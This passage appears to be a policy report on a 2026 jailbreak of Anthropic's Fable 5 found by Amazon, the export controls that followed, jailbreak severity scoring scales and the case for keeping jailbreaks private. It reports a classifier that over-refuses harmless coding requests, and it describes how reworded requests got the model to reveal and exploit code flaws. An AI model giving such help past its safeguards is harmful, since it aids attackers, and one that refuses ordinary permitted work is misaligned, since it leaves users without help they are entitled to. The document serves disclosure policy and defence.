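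At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. It faced criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so Anthropic would have needed a licence even to let a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office use the model she worked on. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

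### Who heard about the jailbreak first?

It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic or the government first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and that Jassy spoke to officials afterwards. *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), an article by TheStreet carried in the Miami Herald, says instead that Amazon's engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, before telling Anthropic. The article gives no source for this, and the date it gives is a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

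Herrera and Nolan's version seems more likely. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, says Anthropic privately sent her the report and that nobody expected the export controls that followed. This suggests that Anthropic had the report before Lutnick's letter arrived. Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", so the written report probably came from Amazon. But Amazon may have sent it on Friday morning, after Jassy had spoken to Bessent. Anthropic doesn't say in either statement when Amazon contacted it.

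It is also unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that governments often seek the company's counsel on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. If the government did ask, Amazon was answering a request rather than going over Anthropic's head. Such a request is hard to reconcile with Jassy bringing up the jailbreak on a call about another subject, though officials might have asked someone else at Amazon.

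### What the report contained

Most public information about the report comes from Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She founded Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

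By her account, Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repairs also revealed the flaws. The researchers then turned the model's output into scripts that test the repairs, in several manual steps.

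Anthropic adds that, in one case, Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only the test scripts. They may be describing the same code, since a good way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop.

### How serious was it?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in the report and says that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. For the exploit demonstration, it lists eight models, all of which could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

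In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique only got past the block on requests that are probably harmless, which Fable 5's classifiers refuse as a safety margin. Moussouris goes further and says it was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day. But Fable 5 had refused the first request, so its safeguards were evidently meant to block this kind of help, and a different request got it anyway. That makes the technique a jailbreak, though a narrow one whose results may have been harmless.

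Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, some of which were already public, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder code, where Fable 5's greater ability might matter. Testing that would require trying the technique on flaws that weaker models miss, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

The administration was worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because none exceeded the level set by Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's position in a post on X, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards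 that separate Fable from Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that it would be hard to call a bypass that lets people operate such a weapon minor.

This argument has some force. Only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. An official who learned on Thursday that one of them had failed couldn't know by Friday how far the failure went, and a short pause would have given everyone time to check. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access, "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated".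 The government may also have checked the findings itself. iClarified (2026), relaying press reports, says security researchers tested Amazon's findings before officials decided on the restrictions.

The jailbreak doesn't explain the whole order, however. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models. Bloomberg's reporters also saw the letter, but wrote that it gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The two reports can both be true if the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it.

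Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access. Tom's Hardware takes this to mean access to Mythos, whereas Nolan says the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch, partly because Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

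Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order.

Amazon has said little about how serious it considered its own finding. Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of its cloud division, wrote about Fable 5's return in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She says the most important objective for the safeguards is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She believes the improved version doesn't give adversaries significant new abilities, and says Amazon's red team worked with Anthropic on the improvements. She doesn't mention the original report or Jassy's conversations with the government.

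### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model.

The government first eased the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the controls, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the government could vet everyone on the list. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but Axios noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had dealt with the concerns.

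On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models, citing its evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

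The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how well the classifier blocks variations on the technique.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so somebody who tries Amazon's technique today may get much the same help from Opus 4.8. Passing requests to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the aim is to keep attackers from using Fable 5's additional abilities, but it does little to prevent the behaviour that Amazon reported.

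The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had warned that any attempt at a fix would only weaken the model for defenders. The false alarms partly support her warning, because a programmer with an ordinary bug may now get an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms.

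Researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards too, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason for the ban. But this is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI doesn't seem to have published its results. Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

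### What outsiders could check

While the government was deciding what to do, the public could not see Amazon's report or any tests of its findings. Just Security noted that the government had also not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. US law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, and reporters learned what the letter said from copies they obtained.

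More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, later about 100, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that several other models, some of them Chinese, could review code for flaws in a similar way. They were well placed to judge other models' abilities, but Moussouris says that they hadn't read Amazon's report, so they couldn't check whether it contained something more worrying than the public descriptions suggested.

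Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and her post became the main source for everyone else. Kahn relied on it to explain the technique. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, first quoted a magazine that had quoted her, then turned to her post and agreed that the episode was absurd. Much of the public debate therefore depended on one reader, whom Anthropic had chosen and who opposed the order. Her account may well be accurate, and Anthropic's later description largely agrees with it.

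The choice of Moussouris to read the report became part of the dispute. Kahn, citing Axios, reports that an unnamed official said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", and that her involvement might have increased tensions. Her politics would have mattered much less if other experts could have read the report and compared their conclusions with hers.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans from the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick, relying on "publicly available accounts" of his order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked him to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, when the government had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had had a chance to fix the problem.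 They requested an answer by 26 June.

After the evening of 12 June, the risk of misuse was an unusually weak reason to keep the report secret, because Fable 5 was offline and nobody outside Anthropic could use the technique on it. Anthropic also said that other public models would do the same work without a bypass. Publishing the report might still have helped someone adapt the technique for Fable 5's return, so Amazon and Anthropic had some reason to wait for the new classifier. But neither company released the report when Fable 5 came back, and neither seems to have published it since.

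This was far from coordinated disclosure. Only three days passed between the release and the order, and the details stayed private after the fix.

### What Anthropic promised afterwards

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it made several commitments about how it would handle future jailbreaks. The table lists the main ones alongside the details Anthropic left out.

| Commitment | Details left out |
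|---|---|
| Quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and notify the appropriate parts of the government | What counts as significant; a deadline for the notice |
| Give the government the new safeguards it builds in response, for independent testing | Whether anyone will publish the results |
| Create a team to monitor "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock | Which channels; how soon a finder will get an answer |
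| Start deploying preliminary measures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind | Response times for less severe jailbreaks |
| Give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards | How long before release |

Herzog praised Anthropic's "SLAs" (promised service levels, such as response times) for handling reports, but the only response time in the announcement is "immediately", for the most severe jailbreaks. Anthropic also promised to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them and to join a planned government clearinghouse for software flaws. It made no similar promise to notify the public or other developers about a jailbreak.

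These commitments might not have prevented the June order. Anthropic says it had reviewed the technique and considered it minor, so under its own rules it might not have notified the government. Round-the-clock monitoring can keep a report from sitting unread over a weekend, but in June the two sides disagreed about a finding they both knew about. Anthropic has therefore also begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

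The order may also have made AI developers less willing to be open with the government about their models, a risk that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned about in June. Anthropic has promised to be more open, and says the government should put such rules into law and apply them equally to all the leading developers. Until that happens, a competitor that finds a similar jailbreak in its own model could decide not to report it because of what happened to Fable 5.

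## How is the severity of a jailbreak scored?

The industry has no agreed scale yet. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from CJS-0 to CJS-4. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released a similar scale but advised people not to rely on it yet. On both scales, the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

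A company that receives jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first and, if it runs a bounty, how much to pay. Since the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic also has to decide which jailbreaks are "significant" enough to report to the government. A company can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because there will always be more of them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt.

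A common scale would also help the public interpret test results. Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that one set of outside tests was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. That is true, but without a common scale readers can't tell how severe those jailbreaks were.

### Anthropic's four criteria

The first criterion, capability gain, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. Anthropic lowers the score if the output is unreliable, because the attacker then needs more expertise to use it. For example, if a jailbroken model lists 100 flaws in a program and only five are real, the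 attacker must be able to pick out the five.

Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization measures how little effort it takes to turn a jailbreak into a working attack. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works with a single prompt on the first or second try scores high. This criterion concerns skill with language models rather than the hacking skill considered under capability gain, so a jailbreak could be very useful to expert hackers but too fiddly for most of them to use.

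Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0. The scale also has a step for techniques that ordinary red-teaming would find, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

### How the scores combine

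Anthropic adds up the four scores and uses the total to rate the jailbreak as informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). If the capability gain is 0, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is public and easy to use and works on everything.

Severity is meant to rise roughly exponentially, with each level "several times more serious than the last". If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

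Anthropic can raise the calculated level but not lower it. It can raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak has no near-term fix, becomes much worse when combined with another known jailbreak, or has already produced something dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

Mitchell gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

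In one of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that let attackers run almost any code on affected systems. The flaw became public in December 2021, and about a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak gets CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore 0.

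### The Frontier Model Forum's version

On 30 June, Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in drafting the scale. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are these four companies, Meta and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the Forum's scale "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

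The Forum scores each of its four criteria from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The Forum adds severity and likelihood to get a rating from low to critical.

A jailbreak gets the top score of 3 for capability gain if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. It gets a 3 for scope if the technique works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. It gets a 3 for ease of deployment if a novice can set off an automated attack with little effort.

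The main change is that capability gain sets both a lower and an upper limit on the other scores. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security practices should deal with it. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026.

### Software scores and bounty tests

Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do anything. It also depends on the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, according to ProperSky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score*.

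Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* reported that Log4Shell got a CVSS score of 10.0 when it became public, and IBM still lists it at 10. The unchanged score makes sense because an unpatched server is no safer now than in 2021. Unlike CVSS, which rates the flaw itself, Anthropic's scale rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's other options.

CVSS would also fit jailbreaks poorly, because a jailbreak can leave the developer's own systems unharmed, and the victims are the people the user goes on to attack.

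Resilient Cyber warns that companies have often misused CVSS by choosing what to fix from the score alone. It cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, and says the US government has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers more context. A jailbreak score also lacks context, because the same technique is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, and only the company using the model knows which it has. None of Anthropic's four criteria covers whether criminals are already using the jailbreak, though Anthropic could raise the level for that reason.

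In the biology bounties, a technique has to get every question answered, and Anthropic has judged the answers against those of the same model without safeguards. To score capability gain, Anthropic instead compares the jailbroken model with whatever else attackers can use. A jailbreak that restores nearly all of a mediocre model's abilities could therefore pass the bounty test but score nothing for capability gain.

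The 0DIN bounty programme has its own formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

10 × (0.25 × *vendors* + 0.15 × *models* + 0.3 × *flexibility* + 0.3 × *danger*)

Here *vendors* and *models* are the shares of tested companies and models that the jailbreak works on. The other two terms measure how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the output is. 0DIN also uses a threshold to decide whether a result is eligible.

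### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose an expert spends four months on a jailbreak that gets one company's model to find a critical, previously unknown flaw in a popular web server. The jailbreak works for nothing else, and she reports it privately. Meanwhile, a prompt posted on a forum gets every leading model to help with all kinds of hacking, but the help is no better than what a free model gives without a jailbreak.

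Suppose 0DIN tests ten models from five companies. The expert's jailbreak affects one company in five and one model in ten. If it gets 0 for flexibility and 1 for danger, its score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65. The forum prompt gets 1 for everything except danger. If it gets 0.5 for danger, its score is 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.15) = 8.5.

| Scale | Expert's jailbreak | Forum prompt |
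|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Up to 4 points for capability gain and few or none for the rest; Anthropic could raise the level because of the flaw it found | CJS-0 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Up to 3 points for capability gain and few or none for the rest | 0 for capability gain, which limits the rest |
| A test that requires answers to every question | Fails | Passes, if the answers are detailed enough |
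| 0DIN | 3.65 | 8.5 |
| CVSS | Perhaps 10, but for the flaw in the web server | No software flaw to score |

Anthropic's ranking seems right for a government worried about new attacks, because the expert's jailbreak threatens millions of websites, while the forum prompt gives attackers nothing they don't already have. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* likewise argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous if they target high-risk fields. But 0DIN's score is more useful to someone who wants to know how many companies have a weakness to fix.

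Anthropic's draft is very sensitive to small disagreements about capability gain. Suppose a second reviewer thinks the forum prompt gives slightly better help than the free model, and scores it 1 instead of 0. Scoring no longer stops there, so the prompt's high scores for breadth, ease and discoverability also count, and it could end up well above CJS-0. On the Forum's scale, the four scores would add up to 10 out of 12 (1 + 3 + 3 + 3), but the ceiling should keep the rating down.

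### Which models set the baseline?

A good reason to let the baseline move is that an advanced capability today may be commonplace defensive practice later, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out. With a fixed baseline, companies would spend more and more time on jailbreaks that gave attackers nothing new.

But the baseline can change quickly, and it depends on which model the scorer picks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes tests that Anthropic ran on GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Google Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Two other downloadable models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek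 V4.1 Flash, scored 0%.

A jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos's ability to write exploits would therefore have a large capability gain relative to Kimi K3 but a small one relative to GLM-5.3. A jailbreak that deserved a 4 in July might deserve a much lower score by autumn, even if the developer fixed nothing.

Other companies' weak safeguards could also lower the score a developer gives a jailbreak. If the baseline includes jailbroken models, and one technique works on five companies' models, each company can argue that its own model adds nothing beyond the other four. All five could then give the technique a 0. Under 0DIN's formula, a technique scores higher if it works on several companies' models.

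The framework might not have settled the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic and the government would at least have known that they disagreed about capability gain, but someone would still have had to choose which flaws to use when comparing Fable 5 with weaker models.

The government may also have its own baseline. Federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what the most advanced models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). If officials score jailbreaks against classified results, neither the finder nor the public can check the comparison.

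### How secrecy lowers the score

Giving a public jailbreak a higher score is reasonable, because more people can use it and the developer has less time to respond. But a confidential technique scores 0, apparently even if it was easy to find. If a student finds a jailbreak in an afternoon and reports it confidentially, another student could find it the next day. A score of 0 would understate that risk, especially if independent rediscovery is becoming more common for jailbreaks, as Anthropic says it is for software flaws.

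If a developer gives a private report low priority and the frustrated finder then publishes the jailbreak, its score rises. That may make her look responsible for the danger, though the technique hasn't changed. The Forum's scale seems better on this point. According to Tom's Hardware, a 0 for ease of discovery means that finding the jailbreak takes a lot of computing power, special access or specialised infrastructure. By that standard, the student's jailbreak would score above 0 whether or not she published it.

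### Who should do the scoring?

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to score them low, since a high score may mean urgent work, embarrassment and notifying the government. The rule against lowering a level gives little protection, because the developer also chooses the scores that determine the level.

Software companies often score flaws in their own software too, but outsiders can check some of those scores. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JFrog* (2025) compares the values chosen by JFrog, a software company, with NIST's own for the same flaws and reports 85.2% agreement. NIST could do this because the flaws were public. An outsider would need the technique, or at least a good description of it, to check a jailbreak score in the same way, and the bounty NDAs generally forbid participants from sharing either.

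Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the draft as part of an attempt by Anthropic to set rules for the whole industry. Anthropic has asked academics, governments and civil society for criticism, and the Forum's version brings in more companies, but the scale will rate those companies' models too.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, and suggests the security organisation OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI. It considers OWASP the most natural choice because OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, though the publication acknowledges that its author is a founding member of that project. An independent body could make the rules more credible, but outsiders would be no better able to check the scores if developers still applied the rules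 in private.

Outsiders can also run their own tests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Anyone can compare these prices without trusting a developer's judgement, but the prices don't measure how much a jailbreak would help an attacker.

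The security researcher Chema Alonso, writing on El lado del mal, expects Anthropic's scale to make published jailbreaks easier to compare, because many papers report only how many forbidden prompts a technique unblocks. Such comparisons require published scores. The examples in Anthropic's draft are hypothetical or historical, and it is unclear whether any developer has published the score of a jailbreak reported to it.

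## Does keeping jailbreaks private reduce harm?

Keeping a jailbreak private probably reduces harm when it is hard to find, gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere, and reaches a developer who uses the time to fix it. Secrecy helps much less when others are likely to find the same technique soon, or when it also works on the models of companies that haven't heard about it. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software flaws, which people have studied for much longer than jailbreaks.

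### The case for secrecy

People who want to keep jailbreaks private argue that publication helps attackers immediately, that fixes are slow or incomplete, and that the harm may be severe.

Publication probably helps attackers more with jailbreaks than with most software flaws. Readers can paste a published jailbreak prompt as it is, whereas they would have to write code to exploit a published flaw in an image decoder. Even with software flaws, though, publication helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full public disclosure made attacks spread faster and further than limited disclosure did, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report.

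A written technique can also quickly become a product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim posted six techniques for getting past Claude's safeguards on a forum on 31 March. By 21 June he had returned with a hacking tool based on them, which he said he had built around a $4 grey-market access key. A private reporting channel would not have stopped Trim from posting, since he was writing for other criminals. But a researcher who publishes a working prompt may save someone like him the work of finding one.

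The premise that keeping jailbreaks private reduces harm is weak for techniques that are already on forums. It is also weak for techniques that need hours of skilled prompting each time, because few people who read about them could use them.

Developers fix most jailbreaks slowly or incompletely, so a published technique may keep working for a long time. Davies describes a model that his team at AISI broke in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The main exceptions are faults in the software around a model, such as the configuration errors AISI found at OpenAI in 2025. Engineers can repair these completely, and the developer then has little reason to keep them secret.

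A jailbreak could do severe harm if it gets a model to help with biological weapons or find new flaws in widely used software, but it does little harm if it only gets the model to be rude or repeat a chemistry textbook. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) consider a similar choice, whether governments should share information that terrorists could use. Policy makers typically answer that sharing it is dangerous, which the paper calls an incomplete response. The danger of sharing a jailbreak doesn't settle whether to keep it private either, because attackers may get the information anyway and defenders may need it.

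### The case for openness

People who favour publishing jailbreaks argue that others will find the flaw anyway, that users and rival developers stay exposed in the meantime, that the developer comes under less pressure to fix it, and that researchers can't build on unpublished results.

The best figures on rediscovery are for software. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in its data had been discovered more than once. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%. The true rates may be higher, since attackers who find a flaw have no reason to report it. A jailbreak that simply combines known tricks is more likely to be rediscovered than one that took a specialist months to develop.

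Rediscovery of a flaw matters only if attackers exploit it before another well-meaning finder reports it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) states that the value of a report depends partly on how likely this is.

Users of ordinary software can protect themselves if they know about a flaw, which an LSE blog post gives as the main benefit of immediate disclosure. This benefit is smaller for jailbreaks, because the victims may never have used the model. However, a company that has built a product on the model could add its own filter or switch to another model. A rival developer could also test its own models for the same weakness, so the benefit is greatest for techniques that work on several companies' models.

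A developer may also feel less pressure to fix a flaw that stays private. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, expects companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is best for society. A jailbreak that helps scammers, for instance, does the developer little harm while it stays private. The pressure is less likely to fade for biology jailbreaks, which worry OpenAI and Anthropic enough that they pay people to report them.

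It is harder to show that publicity leads to better safeguards. Project Zero's experience with deadlines suggests that the threat of publication speeds up individual repairs. But Rescorla wrote in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that there was no good evidence that embarrassment pushes vendors to produce more secure software in the first place.

Keeping a jailbreak private hinders research most when it is a new kind of jailbreak. Other researchers lose very little by not seeing another variation on a familiar technique.

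### Rescorla's case against disclosure

Rescorla's main argument was more radical. He doubted that finding and disclosing software flaws made people safer at all.

He imagines the first person anywhere to discover a flaw. If she tells the vendor, it publishes a fix, and attackers learn of the flaw at the same moment. Many users are slow to install the fix, so attackers break into their machines, at a total cost of *C*pub. If she tells nobody, perhaps nothing happens. But an attacker may rediscover the flaw, with probability *p*. A small group then exploits it secretly, at a cost of *C*priv, until it becomes public and the cost of *C*pub follows anyway. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

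*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

Suppose public exploitation does 100 units of harm and secret exploitation does 25. Disclosure is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 100/(100 + 25), or 80%. This calculation favors disclosure, because Rescorla assumes that every rediscovery is by an attacker.

The threshold depends heavily on how much damage a small group can do. Tödtmann (2004) objected on a mailing list that Rescorla had overlooked large automated attacks. If the damage from secret exploitation is 300 instead of 25, the threshold falls to 25%. His objection seems relevant to jailbreaks, since one person with an automated hacking tool can attack many targets. Even so, all the software rates Herr and colleagues measured are below 25%.

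Rescorla used a public database of flaws to estimate the chance of rediscovery and found little sign that years of searching were depleting the undiscovered flaws. In the case most favourable to disclosure, half the flaws were still undiscovered after about two and a half years. If that many flaws remain, two people will seldom find the same one. He warned that the data were poor, and one reader of the thread said his own experience was "very much the opposite". Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

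Someone who finds a jailbreak can tell the developer, who can fix it without telling anyone else. Rescorla leaves this option out of his formula, but he says in a footnote that silent fixes change the calculation and might make finding flaws worthwhile. He worried, though, that attackers could compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch had repaired.

That worry mostly disappears when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change a classifier without requiring users to install anything or giving attackers a patch to study. Private reporting should therefore work better for ChatGPT or Claude than for the software Rescorla had in mind. It achieves very little for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't change the copies and, as Davies points out, attackers can remove the safeguards altogether.

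Rescorla also limits his argument to new examples of known kinds of flaw, and says that research into new kinds may well be worthwhile. In a message that Rescorla (2004) quotes, Ariel Waissbein similarly says that the benefit comes when the security community "learns from its mistakes" and builds a theory around them. As a rough rule for jailbreaks, this suggests publishing what is new about a technique rather than another prompt of a familiar kind. But a new kind of jailbreak may also be the hardest to fix, and so the most dangerous to publish early.

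### Swire's hidden pits

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. An army keeps its defences secret because disclosure would mostly help the enemy. Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect disclosure to help defenders more. Secrecy hardly matters if disclosure helps neither side, and if it would greatly help both, the usual answer is to share the information with selected defenders.

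The details of an unfixed universal jailbreak for biology would help attackers a great deal and would also help other developers, but hardly anyone else. There are only a few leading developers, so a finder could tell them privately. Swire thinks public disclosure is most useful when many third parties need the information and can't be told without also telling attackers. That is true of a flaw in a program that millions of people have installed, but much less so of a jailbreak.

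Swire's 2001 draft explains why secrecy often fails in computer security by comparing a hidden defense to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but the next one will walk around it, especially if the first has told his friends where it is. Attackers can try a computer system repeatedly with little effort, so they soon learn where its hidden defenses are.

The same is largely true of classifiers, because people can try many prompts and learn from each refusal. But a developer can make repeated attempts harder by banning accounts. It can also retrain its classifiers. This resembles Swire's suggestion of filling in old pits and digging new ones so that old maps are useless, but it only helps if the new version no longer has the old gap.

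Swire makes an exception for hidden cameras. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but he can walk past a camera many times without noticing it. By the same reasoning, a developer has more reason to hide how it monitors accounts than to hide the general design of its classifiers, which attackers can partly work out by testing them.

### When does secrecy stop paying?

Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that someone else finds a private jailbreak. The chance that nobody finds it in six months is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The chance that someone has it by then is

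1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%.

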